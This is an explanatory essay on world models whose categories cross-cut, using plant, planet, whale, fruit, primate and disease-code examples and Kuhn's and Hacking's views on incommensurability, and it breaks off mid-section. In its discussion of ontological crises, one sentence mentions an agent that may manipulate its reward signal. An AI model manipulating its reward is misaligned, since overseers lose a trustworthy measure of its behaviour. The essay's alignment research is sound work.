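# Cross-cutting ontologies: when neither a human's nor an AI's world model refines the other

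## What does it mean for two world models to cross-cut?

A world model is an agent's representation of the states the world can be in and how those states change. Two models of the same world cross-cut when each distinguishes some states that the other treats as the same. For example, a street map and a soil map of the same town cross-cut if one street runs over both clay and chalk and one bed of clay lies under many streets. Neither map is a less detailed version of the other, and adding detail about streets would not turn the street map into a soil map.

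Philosophers and historians of science know cross-cutting from rival classifications of the same things. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence because people state what they want in human categories, while a trained system may predict using different ones. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) call matching human concepts with the representations inside machine-learning systems a central challenge for interpretable AI.

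The term "world model" has a wide and a narrow use. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the AI literature, uses it for a compact representation of an environment together with a prediction of how that environment may change. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use it only for the representation of states and leave the effects of actions to future work. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a real living room in all its detail, the model is the robot's position on a floor plan, and a function maps each state of the room to a point on the plan. Many states of the room map to the same point, since somebody can move a lamp without changing where the robot is.

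That function already determines how the model groups states, because two states belong together when the model gives them the same description. Good predictions do not reveal the grouping. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and they see little use in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

### The test for refinement

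The ontology of a world model is the set of variables and categories it uses to describe the world. Each variable partitions the possible states into cells, one for each value, so that every state falls into exactly one cell. For example, suit divides a pack of playing cards into four cells, and colour divides it into two. When an ontology has several variables, its overall partition puts two states in the same cell only if they have the same value for every variable.

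Two world models cross-cut when neither refines the other. Model A refines model B if every cell of A lies inside one cell of B; B then coarsens A. In a deck of cards, suit refines colour, because all spades are black, all hearts are red, and so on. Rank does not refine colour, since the four aces include two red cards and two black ones. Colour does not refine rank either, so rank and colour cross-cut.

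Two other versions of the test are often easier to use. First, A refines B when B merges every pair of states that A merges. To prove that two models cross-cut, it is therefore enough to find one pair of states that A merges and B separates, and another that B merges and A separates. Second, A refines B exactly when A's category determines B's category, as a card's suit determines its colour. A translation map is a function, possibly with random output, from the states of one model to those of another, and only refinement guarantees a map without randomness.

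Any two models, even ones that cross-cut, have a common coarsening (the finest model that both refine) and a common refinement (the coarsest model that refines both). Either may be useless for a given purpose.

### Six plants, sorted twice

Suppose a region has six plant species, all equally common. People sort them by use, and an AI system sorts them by chemistry.

| Species | People's category | The AI's category |
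|---|---|---|
| 1 | food | {1} |
| 2 | food | {2, 3} |
| 3 | medicine | {2, 3} |
| 4 | medicine | {4, 5} |
| 5 | ornament | {4, 5} |
| 6 | ornament | {6} |

The AI's model does not refine the human one. Its cell {1} lies inside food and {6} lies inside ornament, but {2, 3} has one member in food and one in medicine, and {4, 5} has one in medicine and one in ornament. The human model does not refine the AI's either, because the AI splits all three human cells. For example, food contains species 1 and 2, which the AI puts in different cells.

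Species 1, 2 and 3 are enough to show the cross-cutting. The AI separates 1 from 2, though both are foods, and groups 2 with 3, which is a medicine. People group together the species in three of the fifteen possible pairs, and the AI does so in two, with no pair in common.

The AI has four categories where people have three, and its model is more detailed about some things, but neither model refines the other. If a person learns that a plant belongs to {2, 3}, the chance that it is food is one half. If the AI learns that a plant is food, the chance that it belongs to {1} is also one half.

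By contrast, an AI that merely knows more than people do might sort the species into {1}, {2}, {3, 4}, {5} and {6}. Each of its cells lies inside a human cell, so a five-line table can translate its reports into human terms without error, losing only detail that people never had. When people talk informally about machines with "alien concepts", they could often mean either a finer ontology like this one or a cross-cutting one, and the two call for quite different remedies.

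The harmless case, in which one partition is finer than the other, quickly becomes less common as the number of things grows. Six things can be partitioned in 203 ways, which gives 20,503 pairs of different partitions. *A000258*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, gives 2,471 pairs in which one partition is finer than the other, if each partition counts as finer than itself. Removing the 203 self-pairs leaves 2,268 nested pairs, so about 89 per cent of the 20,503 pairs cross-cut. The cross-cutting share is 30 per cent for three things and 57 per cent for four. This proves little about any actual human and machine, since neither picks categories at random and both learn from one world, but it does mean that nesting can't be assumed without a reason.

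### Interventions and causal abstraction

A world model sorts states and also describes change, in particular what would follow if somebody acted. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) uses the standard tool for this, the causal model, which consists of variables and equations. Each variable either gets its value from outside the model or has an equation that determines its value from the other variables. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged.

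In their example, ninety-nine voters each vote for or against a proposition, and a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. A fine model has a variable for each voter, each advertisement and the total. A coarse model replaces the voters with three groups of thirty-three, whose members respond to the advertisements in the same way, and replaces the total with a variable for which side won.

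There are two ways to predict the effect of an intervention such as running the first advertisement. We can work out the probabilities of all the individual votes in the fine model and add them up by group, or we can run the advertisement in the coarse model and read off the result. The coarse model is a causal abstraction of the fine one if both methods give the same result for every intervention in question, once states and interventions are translated between the models.

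The phrase "every intervention in question" matters because setting voter 3's vote by hand makes sense in the fine model but has no clear counterpart in a model that has only group totals. Beckers and Halpern therefore allow interventions only on the advertisements. They also show that agreement between the routes is too weak a condition on its own. Two unrelated models can pass in both directions if the only permitted intervention is to do nothing and each model has only one possible starting condition. Their definition of abstraction therefore requires that the translation of states determine the translation of interventions, and that every coarse state correspond to at least one fine state.

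A grouping fails when it merges things that have different effects. Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing three variables with their sum if two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. The same problem can arise with the plants. Take a model with one variable for the species a patient eats and another for what happens next, and suppose that species 1 and 2 nourish, 3 and 4 bring down a fever, and 5 and 6 do nothing. "Give the patient a food plant" has the same outcome whichever food plant is chosen, so the human categories form a causal abstraction of the species-by-species model. "Give the patient a plant from {2, 3}" has no single outcome, because species 2 nourishes and species 3 brings down a fever.

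Which coarse model is sound depends on which effects it has to predict, so the human categories are not always the right ones. Suppose we want to predict the colour that an extract of the plant turns in a test tube, and each of the AI's chemical groups gives its own colour. The AI's categories are then sound, but the human ones are not, because making an extract from a food plant can give either of two colours.

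Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red is shown a crimson target. Saying that the crimson caused the peck is misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. We can add a second bird that pecks at anything dark, whether crimson or navy. Red and dark cross-cut, and each is the right category for one bird, so a model of both birds needs a finer list of colours. That list would be a shared low-level system, because both coarse models are coarsenings of it. It is harder to say whether people and an AI system share such a system.

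### Grouping values and bundling variables

In the plant example, the two models group the values of a single quantity, the species, differently. Models can also differ in which quantities they combine. Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment of a fine causal model with a coarse one breaks down into three operations: dropping some variables, merging several variables into one (a variable merge), and merging several values of a variable into one (a value merge). Cross-cutting can come from either kind of merge.

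World models can also cross-cut in how they bundle variables. Suppose a model records four numbers about a plant: the sugar in its root, the sugar in its leaf, the toxin in its root and the toxin in its leaf. A cook bundles them by organ, into root and leaf, while a chemist bundles them by substance, into sugar and toxin. The refinement test applies to bundles just as it does to cells, and neither bundling refines the other, because each of the cook's bundles contains one number from each of the chemist's.

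As long as the cook and the chemist both keep all four numbers, they partition the possible plants in the same way, and either could write out the other's description. They differ in which actions are simple. Cutting off the root changes one of the cook's variables, but it changes both of the chemist's, by amounts that depend on how much of each substance was in the root.

The cook and the chemist lose information when they add up what they measure. Suppose the cook keeps only the total content of each organ and the chemist keeps only the total of each substance. The cook can no longer distinguish a plant with sugar in its root and leaf from an otherwise identical plant whose leaf contains the same amount of toxin instead of sugar. The chemist can tell these plants apart, but can't tell whether the toxin is in the leaf or the root, which might matter a lot to the cook. The bundles cross-cut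 here, and because the cook and the chemist keep only totals, the values do too.

In a purer case, no information is lost. Geiger and colleagues describe a model in which two variables encode two others in a coordinate system with its axes tilted by 20 degrees. Rotating back recovers the originals exactly. They call this a bijective translation, one that keeps every detail and stays at the same level of grain. Yet if the quantities can take any real value, each tilted variable on its own cross-cuts each original one, much as "how far north-east" cross-cuts "how far north". A person who looked at the system's variables one by one would find cross-cutting everywhere, even though the model as a whole is equivalent to their own.

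Bundles can also overlap, which a partition forbids. In an example from Beckers and Halpern, kinetic energy depends on mass and speed, and potential energy depends on mass and height, so mass belongs to both bundles. An intervention that sets the mass alone has no counterpart in a model that contains only the two energies. Beckers and Halpern recover a usable abstraction by allowing only interventions that set mass, speed and height together. The same problem arises with a grid of 100 by 100 black and white pixels if the coarse model counts the black pixels in the upper half and those in the left half. The upper-left quarter falls under both counts, so they can never differ by more than 2,500 and can't be set independently.

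This is the usual situation in neural networks. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers take a network's concepts to be spread across overlapping sets of neurons, and that earlier theories of causal abstraction could not handle such concepts. They use a more general kind of intervention, which modifies a variable's existing equation instead of replacing it as an ordinary intervention would. An analyst examining a trained network should therefore expect its neurons to cross-cut human variables, but this does not settle whether the network as a whole merges anything people care about.

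### When a goal has no counterpart

Suppose people give the AI in the six-plant example the goal of gathering food. In human terms, the goal assigns 1 to species 1 and 2 and 0 to the rest. In the AI's terms, it assigns 1 to {1} and 0 to {4, 5} and {6}, but it has no single value for {2, 3}, because species 2 is food and species 3 is not. If the AI treats the whole cell as food, half of what it gathers there is medicine. If it skips the cell, it misses half the food. The AI that merely knew more detail would not have this problem, because each of its five cells is either all food or all non-food.

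"Food" is a value-relevant variable here, a variable in the human model that affects what people want. Cross-cutting does harm when the AI's model merges different values of such a variable. A goal that ignored the differences between 2 and 3 and between 4 and 5 would carry over to the AI's model unchanged.

The literature on AI goals calls the wider problem an ontological crisis. De Blanc (2011) uses the term in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* for cases where an agent replaces its ontology and its original goal may no longer be well defined in the new one. His example is an agent with a classical picture of physics and the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. In that picture, temperature is defined by how atoms move. If the agent adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious how it should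 evaluate a state. People go through something similar. The LessWrong entry *ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild preferences that came from that worldview.

One way out is to state the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, because its senses stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, one the agent may try to manipulate. He instead proposes building a translation map between the old ontology and the new.

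A translation between two models can be hard to find, or it can fail to exist, and these two difficulties are easy to confuse. Another LessWrong entry, *ontology identification*, considers the goal of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The goal looks precise, but the agent's representation of carbon atoms may change as its physics improves. Nuclear physics mostly refines the older chemistry, though. It divides carbon into isotopes, all of which are still carbon, so the goal has a definite translation and the engineering problem is to get the agent to find it. Temperature is arguably similar, since physicists do define it for quantum systems. In the plant example, by contrast, someone who knew both models perfectly would still have no value to give to {2, 3}. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a 2016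 thesis from the University of Tartu, allows for such a distinction. It treats ontology identification as covering many problems of unequal difficulty, with changes in the level of detail as only one broad group of them.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a case that may or may not be cross-cutting. People may treat "tree" as a basic category, while an AI uses a different taxonomy for plants and animals that has no such category. When someone asks how many trees are in the garden, Christiano intends the AI to work out the state of the garden in its own terms, map that state to one in the human model, and read off the number. He expects the mapping to lose information. For example, if the AI models bacteria and the human does not, the mapping leaves out the bacteria.

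However, a map that only discards information is a coarsening, and it exists only if the AI's model refines the human one. If the AI had a single category for some trees and some shrubs, and nothing else in its model distinguished them, the question about the garden would have no definite answer in the AI's terms.

The two models cross-cut only because the AI's model contains nothing else. An AI can lack a category and still have the information to reconstruct it. Suppose the AI in the six-plant example has a second variable, leaf shape, with one shape for species 1, 3 and 5 and another for 2, 4 and 6. Leaf shape and chemistry each cross-cut the human categories, but together they identify every species. The AI's whole model now refines the human one, although it still contains no variable that corresponds to food.

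## When have sciences split and merged categories at once?

Scientists often revise a classification by dividing an old group into smaller ones, which only adds detail. Sometimes they also group some of its members with things nobody had grouped them with before, so the new classification cross-cuts the old one. Laws, trades and customs that rely on the old groups don't change automatically, and people have dealt with the mismatch in different ways.

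### Planets

Before Copernicus, European astronomers counted seven planets: the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. A planet was a light that wandered against the fixed stars, so the Earth, which seemed to stand still, was not one. In 1543 Copernicus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun and the Moon goes round the Earth. Astronomers who accepted this came to use "planet" for the bodies that circle the Sun, so the Earth joined the group and the Sun and Moon left it. They later put the Sun with the stars, and the Moon with satellites like the four that Galileo found around Jupiter in 1610.

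Geocentric astronomy grouped the Sun with Mars and kept the Earth apart from both, while heliocentric astronomy groups the Earth with Mars and keeps the Sun apart, so the two schemes cross-cut. The new grouping supports rules that the old one could not. Kepler's third law, published in 1619, relates the time a planet takes to go round the Sun to its distance from it. The law holds for both the Earth and Mars, but the Moon does not fit it, and it doesn't apply to the Sun.

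The old category remained useful. Navigators' almanacs list the positions of the Sun, the Moon and the bright planets side by side, because a sailor measuring angles in the sky needs to know where a light appears, not what it orbits. Astrologers still count the Sun and Moon as planets. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn used the reclassification of the Sun and Moon to argue that a change of theory can also be a change of language.

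### Whales

Linnaeus, the Swedish naturalist who set the pattern for modern biological classification, listed whales among the fishes in 1735. By 1758 he had moved them to the mammals, which separated them from cod and grouped them with cows.

Sixty years later the difference mattered to New York's oil trade. A state law penalized the sale of uninspected fish oil. The inspector, James Maurice, sued a merchant, Samuel Judd, over three casks of whale oil, and the Mayor's Court heard the case on 30 and 31 December 1818. The historian Burnett, in *Trying leviathan*, describes the trial as a contest between the new science of taxonomy and a popular view supported by the Bible.

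Judd's main witness was Samuel Mitchill, a leading American expert on classification. Headliners Foundation's *Is the Whale a Fish?* (2018) reprints a newspaper report from 1 January 1819 in which Mitchill swears, "speaking as a man of Science", that a whale is not a fish. A whaling captain named Preserved Fish agreed, based on his own observation of the animals, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Whales on trial*. The same article quotes Burnett as saying that Mitchill did so badly under questioning that he left the court a laughingstock. The jury decided that whales were fish.

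The whale-oil merchants then took their case to the state legislature. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818* recounts that the legislators passed a new law limiting inspection to fish liver oil. Judd had asked for a new trial, but the judge refused, reasoning that the legislators would not have needed to narrow the law unless the old one had covered whale oil. Maurice resigned because he thought the post was no longer worth much.

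If the aim was to protect buyers from bad oil, whether the state should inspect whale oil depended on how often sellers adulterated it and what that cost their customers. A whale's lungs and milk have no bearing on either question, so neither classification was relevant. The legislators avoided the disputed word by limiting the law to liver oil, a narrower category. Whalers got their oil from blubber and from the sperm whale's head, so the law didn't affect their trade, however people classified whales.

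### Fruit

Botanists and cooks classify fruit differently, and neither classification has replaced the other. To a botanist, a fruit is the part of a plant that develops from the flower's ovary and usually holds the seeds. To a cook, it is a sweet or sharp-tasting plant food that people eat mostly as dessert or a snack. Apples are fruit by both definitions and carrots by neither. A tomato is a fruit only to the botanist, and rhubarb, which is a leaf stalk, is a fruit only to the cook.

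American courts had to choose between these definitions because the duties on imported fruit and vegetables differed. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), a family of importers sued to recover the duty that the New York customs collector had charged on their tomatoes as vegetables. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against them. It accepted that tomatoes are botanically fruit, but held that the Tariff Act of 1883 used the words in their common meaning, and that people eat tomatoes with the main part of dinner and not as dessert. In 1947 the United States Customs Court applied similar reasoning to rhubarb and classified it as a fruit for tariff purposes, because Americans ate it as one.

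The parties in *Nix* agreed on the facts about the tomato. The justices had to work out which of two sound classifications the legislators had in mind, and more botany would not have helped them. The botanical classification predicts that if insects and wind stop pollinating a garden, most apple trees and tomato plants will produce little or nothing, while the rhubarb will grow as before. The culinary one predicts that apples and rhubarb will work in a pie and tomatoes probably won't.

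These cases show that a category people care about can survive for a long time beside a scientific category that cross-cuts it. The cook's idea of fruit survived because the botanical definition didn't affect people's ability to see, smell and taste. Shoppers can tell an apple from a tomato even if they accept that both are botanical fruits. An agent that recorded only whether something had grown from an ovary couldn't reconstruct the cook's category from its records.

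### Two lists of primates

Famous cases are poor evidence of how common cross-cutting is, since people remember the ones that end in court. Measuring how common it is requires comparing two whole classifications, category by category. *Two Influential Primate Classifications Logically Aligned* (Franz, Pier and colleagues, 2016) does this for the primates in the 1993 and 2005 editions of *Mammal Species of the World*, a standard reference work. The 1993 edition has 317 primate groups, counting every species, genus, family and higher group, and the 2005 edition has 483.

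Any group in one edition relates to any group in the other in one of five ways: they have the same members, the first contains the second, the second contains the first, they share some members while each has others of its own, or they share none. Only the fourth, which Franz and colleagues call overlap, resembles the way the AI's cell {2, 3} overlaps both food and medicine in the plant example.

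| Relation between a 2005 group and a 1993 group | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same members | 283 |
| The 2005 group contains the 1993 group and more | 2,053 |
| The 1993 group contains the 2005 group and more | 1,649 |
| Overlap: some shared members, and each group has others | 49 |
| No shared members | 149,077 |

People who knew the animals supplied 402 of these relations, mostly between species, and a computer program deduced the rest. For example, if a 2005 species falls inside a 1993 species, it must also fall inside the 1993 genus that contains that species. Of the 4,034 pairs that share any members, 49 (about 1.2 per cent) overlap without either category containing the other.

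The monkey family Cebidae is a clear example. In the 1993 edition of *Mammal Species of the World*, it included capuchins and howler monkeys, while marmosets had their own family. In the 2005 edition, it included capuchins and marmosets, and howler monkeys were in another family. Both versions of Cebidae include capuchins, but most of their other members differ.

Many of the other overlaps arise only because biologists discovered new species. The 2005 list includes 24 species discovered after the 1993 edition went to press, and Franz and colleagues treat these as lying outside every 1993 group. A 2005 suborder that contains one new lemur therefore cannot lie inside the 1993 group "Primates", although everyone would call the lemur a primate. Of the 22 overlaps they describe among the higher groups, 16 involve the 1993 "Primates". If we define a group by shared traits instead of by a list of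 known members, the new lemur already belonged to the primates in 1993, and these overlaps become ordinary containment. Franz and colleagues discuss this option but did not take it because neither edition defines its higher groups by traits.

In another way, the figure of 49 understates cross-cutting, because two classifications can cross-cut without a single overlapping pair. The 2005 edition splits one 1993 species of mouse lemur into three and merges four 1993 species of night monkey into two. Each edition separates animals that the other groups together, but within the mouse lemurs or the night monkeys, one edition is simply more detailed. This patchwork kind of cross-cutting is fairly harmless. If an AI gave plant species 1 and 2 a category each and put species 3 to 6 in one category, its model would cross-cut the human one, but the goal of gathering food would carry over exactly, because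 food would be the AI's first two categories.

The zoologist Colin Groves wrote the primate lists in both editions, so the count measures how much one expert revised his own scheme in twelve years. Two rival experts, or a person and an AI, might differ much more.

The revision has already caused trouble for people who search by name. Franz and colleagues found 300 pairs of groups at the same rank that have the same name, the same members or both, but only 203 have both. A search for *Microcebus murinus*, the grey mouse lemur, in an international database returned about 540 records of specimens collected from 1883 to 2011. The 1993 edition uses that name for animals that the 2005 edition divides among three species. A curator can convert a 2005 identification into a 1993 one without looking at the specimen, but the reverse conversion needs more information, such as where the animal was caught.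 When groups overlap, conversion in either direction needs more information than the group alone.

### Disease codes

American doctors and hospitals record diagnoses using codes from the International Classification of Diseases, which insurers use for payment and researchers use to track illness. On 1 October 2015, the United States replaced the ninth revision, ICD-9-CM, with the tenth, ICD-10-CM. The number of codes rose from just under 14,000 to about 69,000 (Caskey, Abutahoun and colleagues, 2018, *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification*). Although it has five times as many codes, the new system does not simply refine the old one.

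When the United States moved from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM diagnosis codes, the federal government published two translation files, one from old codes to new and one from new to old. In *The discriminatory cost of ICD-10-CM transition between clinical specialties* (2013), Boyd, Li and colleagues treated the codes as points and the translations as arrows between them, then sorted the patterns the arrows made. Some old codes had one exact equivalent, some split into several new codes, some merged with others into one new code, and some had no counterpart. In the remaining pattern, which they call convoluted, several old and several new codes link to one another, and the arrows in one direction do not match those in the other. Overall, 36 per cent of diagnoses were convoluted, with the share ranging from 5 per cent in haematology to 60 per cent in obstetrics and injuries.

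Grief, Patel and colleagues, in *Simulation of ICD-9 to ICD-10-CM Transition for Family Medicine*, work through a tangle in the codes for diabetes:

- Old code 250.00, type 2 diabetes without complications, translates to new code E11.9, and E11.9 translates back to 250.00.
- New code E13.9, other specified diabetes without complications, translates back to two old codes, 250.00 and 249.00. The code 249.00 was for secondary diabetes, which results from another condition.

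If the translations are right, 250.00 and E13.9 partly overlap. Some patients with the old code 250.00 belong under E11.9, and some with the new code E13.9 would once have had 249.00. A clinic that counts its type 2 patients across the switch could see the number rise because an analyst treated 250.00 as the old equivalent of E13.9.

In obstetrics, ICD-10-CM codes record the trimester, as Caskey and colleagues note, whereas many of the old codes recorded whether the woman had given birth during that episode of care. Neither fact determines the other, which probably explains part of the very high share of tangles in obstetrics.

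Some convoluted translations between codes still make sense to doctors. Caskey and colleagues asked practising internists to judge 295 codes, 235 with convoluted translations and 60 common codes with simple ones. The internists judged 166 of the translations clinically sound. The rest lost a distinction that matters to doctors, required a choice between codes with no clear difference, or paired conditions that were not the same. The internists' first judgements agreed only moderately, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

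Other reviews give very different error rates. Grief and colleagues report that, among 53 common convoluted codes in family medicine, only 3 translations were rejected by at least two of three physicians. In emergency medicine, Jacob Krive and colleagues found 23 per cent of the convoluted translations to be clinically incorrect, according to HealthDay. The specialties differ, but some of the gap probably comes from the standard each group of doctors applied.

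### What the switch cost

*Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) used insurance claims from more than 18 million people between 2010 and 2017 to examine how the switch affected the statistics. It compared three schemes that group the thousands of codes into disease categories. In October 2015, 20 of the 127 categories in a scheme that the government uses to adjust payments to insurers rose or fell in prevalence by at least 20 per cent. So did 46 of the 282 categories in another widely used scheme. None of the 19 broad chapters of the World Health Organization's scheme changed that much.

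The payment scheme's count of heart attacks immediately rose by 131.5 per cent because its maintainers had begun to include a milder-looking type, one without a particular sign on the electrocardiogram. The other detailed scheme already included this type, and its count showed no meaningful change. The payment scheme's count of diabetes with chronic complications also rose by 92 per cent, largely because single new codes now link diabetes to conditions that doctors used to code separately.

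Such jumps matter when money or research depends on a category, but their cost is hard to estimate. Caskey and colleagues cite estimates of 475 million to 1.5 billion dollars for the national transition, including training and implementation. Boyd and colleagues found that convoluted diagnoses accounted for 27 per cent of the costs of 24,008 emergency department visits, though this is the total cost recorded under those codes, not a loss. Grief and colleagues report that professional coders still took 50 per cent longer a year after learning the new system. Paying for that extra time would cost a family doctor about 7,300 dollars a year. But the number of new codes would slow coders down even if every new code refined an old one.

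The effect on total payments could be tiny. Mills, Butler and colleagues, who worked for the company 3M, recoded 2010 hospital data and estimated that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, would pay hospitals 0.04 per cent less. They warn that the estimate depends heavily on how one translates the old codes. Payments for particular hospitals and diseases could still change a lot, since gains and losses can offset each other.

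### People who knew both schemes

All of these translations relied on people who understood both classifications. Mitchill knew the new taxonomy and knew what New Yorkers meant by fish. The justices in *Nix* knew both meanings of fruit. Franz and colleagues had experts compare the two primate lists, and they stress that the experts' judgements are not "objective" and that other users could reasonably produce a different alignment. The officials who wrote the translation files for disease codes could read the definitions in both code books, and the internists who reviewed their work could imagine a patient for each code.

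Automatic matching doesn't yet remove this dependence. *On embedding-based automatic mapping of clinical classification system* describes a method that matches codes between versions of the disease classification by the meaning of their descriptions. It allows each old code at most one new code, and it mainly looks for exact equivalents. It can find the easy matches, which its authors take to be the majority, but it can't represent that E13.9 belongs partly with 250.00 and partly with 249.00.

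The people involved could also examine the same whale, specimen or patient, and they disagreed mostly about what to call it. An AI system may have categories that no person has learned to use, with no written definitions and no expert to consult. We can't estimate from the historical cases how hard it would be to translate such categories. Those cases may also make translation look easier than it usually is, because historians can describe a cross-cutting category only if somebody remembered the old one well enough to compare the two.

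## Can theories with cross-cutting kinds be translated?

Mitchill understood both senses of "fish", but people who know two classifications can't always translate one into the other. Thomas Kuhn spent the last part of his career arguing that in some cases no translation is possible.

Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend introduced the idea of incommensurable theories in 1962. Kuhn first used "incommensurable" for many mismatches between rival scientists, including differences in their methods and in what they observe. *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name* (McDonough 2003) describes how Kuhn narrowed the term. By 1982, he called two theories incommensurable when they could not both be translated into a single language "without residue or loss". In later essays he traced the problem to kind terms, which are words for sorts of things, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet".

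Kuhn held that kind terms obey a no-overlap principle, under which two kinds can't share members unless one contains the other, as "animal" contains "dog". No dog is also a cat, and no gold ring is also a silver ring. If people found a creature that was both a dog and a cat, they would have to redesign part of their classification, not just add a word. Kuhn mentions the duck-billed platypus as a more realistic case.

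The principle is plausible because people use kind terms to make predictions. We expect a silver ring to tarnish and a gold ring not to. If a ring could be fully gold and fully silver, we would have to predict both that it will tarnish and that it won't.

Suppose a modern astronomer wants to use the geocentric word "planet" alongside the modern one. Both kinds include Mars, but neither contains the other. If the no-overlap principle is right, a single language can't have both as kind terms, so the astronomer has no translation for the old word.

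### Learning a language without translating it

Kuhn thought people with different kinds could still understand each other. One of his examples is the French adjective *doux*, which applies to honey, wool, underseasoned soup and a gentle slope. A translator has to choose "sweet", "soft", "bland" or "gentle" depending on the context, and each choice loses the connection with the word's other uses. But an English speaker can learn *doux* as French children do, from examples, and then use it correctly.

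Kuhn had a similar experience with Aristotle's physics. He had studied Newtonian mechanics, and at first he thought Aristotle's writings on motion were full of obvious errors. He then realized Aristotle used "motion" for change in general, so an acorn's growth into an oak counted as motion, just as a stone's fall did. McDonough quotes Kuhn as saying that he "to some extent learned to think like" an Aristotelian physicist. Kuhn still saw difficulties in the theory, but few looked like simple mistakes.

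McDonough compares this with learning a new card game. In Panguingue, a player can lay down three cards of one suit in sequence, while in Canasta sequences don't count. An experienced Panguingue player who takes up Canasta may hold on to cards for a sequence, which a complete beginner would never think of doing. But that player already has most of the skills Canasta requires, and can learn it without finding a Canasta equivalent for "sequence".

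If Kuhn is right, a person might be able to learn an AI system's categories even if no human words translate them. People learn kind terms from examples, and an AI's developers can often collect as many examples of its classifications as they like. But a person might still not see what the examples have in common.

### Hacking's three cases

The philosopher Ian Hacking gave Kuhn's idea a more exact form in 1993. In his account, the kinds of a science form trees. One kind at the base of a tree, such as "arthropod", contains all the others, and branches that have split never rejoin. Khalidi (1998), in *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories*, summarizes what Hacking thought could happen when we compare two such classifications:

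- Their categories coincide. Translation is possible, because each old kind has a new one to match it.
- The categories of one subdivide the lowest categories of the other. Hacking thought that this blocks translation, because the older science recognized no kinds below its lowest ones, so no expression in the new science names the same sort of kind.
- Their categories overlap. Translation fails because the kinds belong to different trees.

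Hacking was probably too strict about subdivision. The discovery of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses, subdivided carbon, but chemists could keep using the word "carbon" for the same stuff. McDonough points out that Hacking was unsure whether a science must have lowest kinds. Without that condition, only overlap prevents translation. This fits the refinement test, which also allows translation from a finer classification into a coarser one.

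Hacking used these trees to make sense of Kuhn's remark that rival scientists work in different worlds. In his view, individual things stay the same through a scientific revolution, and only the kinds scientists sort them into change.

### Fleas, atoms and poisons

Khalidi replies that legitimate scientific kinds often cross-cut. Tapeworms and fleas are parasites, and fleas and flies are insects, but neither category includes all three. Nobody thinks parasitologists and entomologists hold incommensurable theories. Larva, pupa and adult are stages that cut across insect species, and solid, liquid and gas cut across the chemical elements.

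Atoms are a clear example, which Khalidi illustrates with a diagram in *Natural Categories and Human Kinds*. An atom's atomic number is the number of protons in its nucleus, and its mass depends almost entirely on the protons and neutrons together. Carbon-14 has the same atomic number as carbon-12 but a different mass, and almost the same mass as nitrogen-14 but a different atomic number. Each classification supports laws that the other doesn't. Chemists use atomic number to predict which bonds an atom will form, and physicists use mass to predict how sharply a magnet will bend a beam of charged atoms.

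Hacking (2007) later described another such case in *Natural Kinds*. Physicists divide atoms into bosons, which can share a quantum state, and fermions, which can't. He explains that nearly every element has isotopes of both sorts. Helium-4 is a boson and helium-3 is a fermion. Because of this difference, liquid helium-4 begins to flow without friction at about 2 degrees above absolute zero, while helium-3 has to be nearly a thousand times colder.

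McDonough finds overlaps even in the periodic table, which many people would consider a model of tidy classification. Its columns group elements into families, but chemists also divide the elements into metals, semimetals and nonmetals. One family includes nitrogen (a nonmetal), arsenic (a semimetal) and bismuth (a metal), and the metals belong to many different families.

Hacking had foreseen this type of objection. He noted that "poison" overlaps both "vegetable" and "mineral", since hemlock is a poisonous plant and arsenic a poisonous mineral. He accepted that "poison" is a scientific category, but denied that it is a "real kind", a term he took from John Stuart Mill. A real kind has an inexhaustible number of properties to discover beyond the ones that define it. Hacking thought that poisons have little in common besides the power to kill people who swallow them. He therefore limited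 his claim that kinds can't overlap to real kinds.

Hacking may be right about "poison", but his defence works only if every cross-cutting category is like it. Khalidi argues that "parasite" isn't. Parasitologists have found that certain triggers make a parasite change from its infective stage to its parasitic one, and that others start each later stage of its development in the host. Nobody could have inferred this from the definition of a parasite. McDonough also asks how we could ever know that the properties left to discover are inexhaustible. If chemists learned everything about strong electrolytes, the compounds that break up completely into ions in solution, they would surely go on using the category.

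In his more recent book *Natural Kinds*, Khalidi (2023) rejects Mill's requirement altogether. He takes kinds to be properties, or clusters of properties, that regularly cause others, and he counts even a property that causes only one other. This weak requirement would admit many more overlapping kinds.

Hacking also looked for support in the work of Fred Sommers, who studied which things a word can sensibly describe, whether truly or falsely. Sommers argued that two such ranges can overlap only if one contains the other. "Tall" isn't an exception, because it has different meanings when applied to stories and to buildings. Khalidi and McDonough both reply that Sommers's claim is much weaker than Kuhn's. "Cows eat meat" is false but makes sense, so "carnivore" and "mammal" can have the same range even though some mammals aren't carnivores and some carnivores aren't mammals.

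### Spelling a category out

It seems easy to translate an overlapping category by listing what it contains. The geocentric "planet" means any of seven bodies, and a modern astronomer has a name for each. In the plant example, a botanist who has words for all six species can tell the AI that "food" means species 1 or species 2. Any overlapping category is a union of finer cells, so it can be translated this way if somebody has words for those cells.

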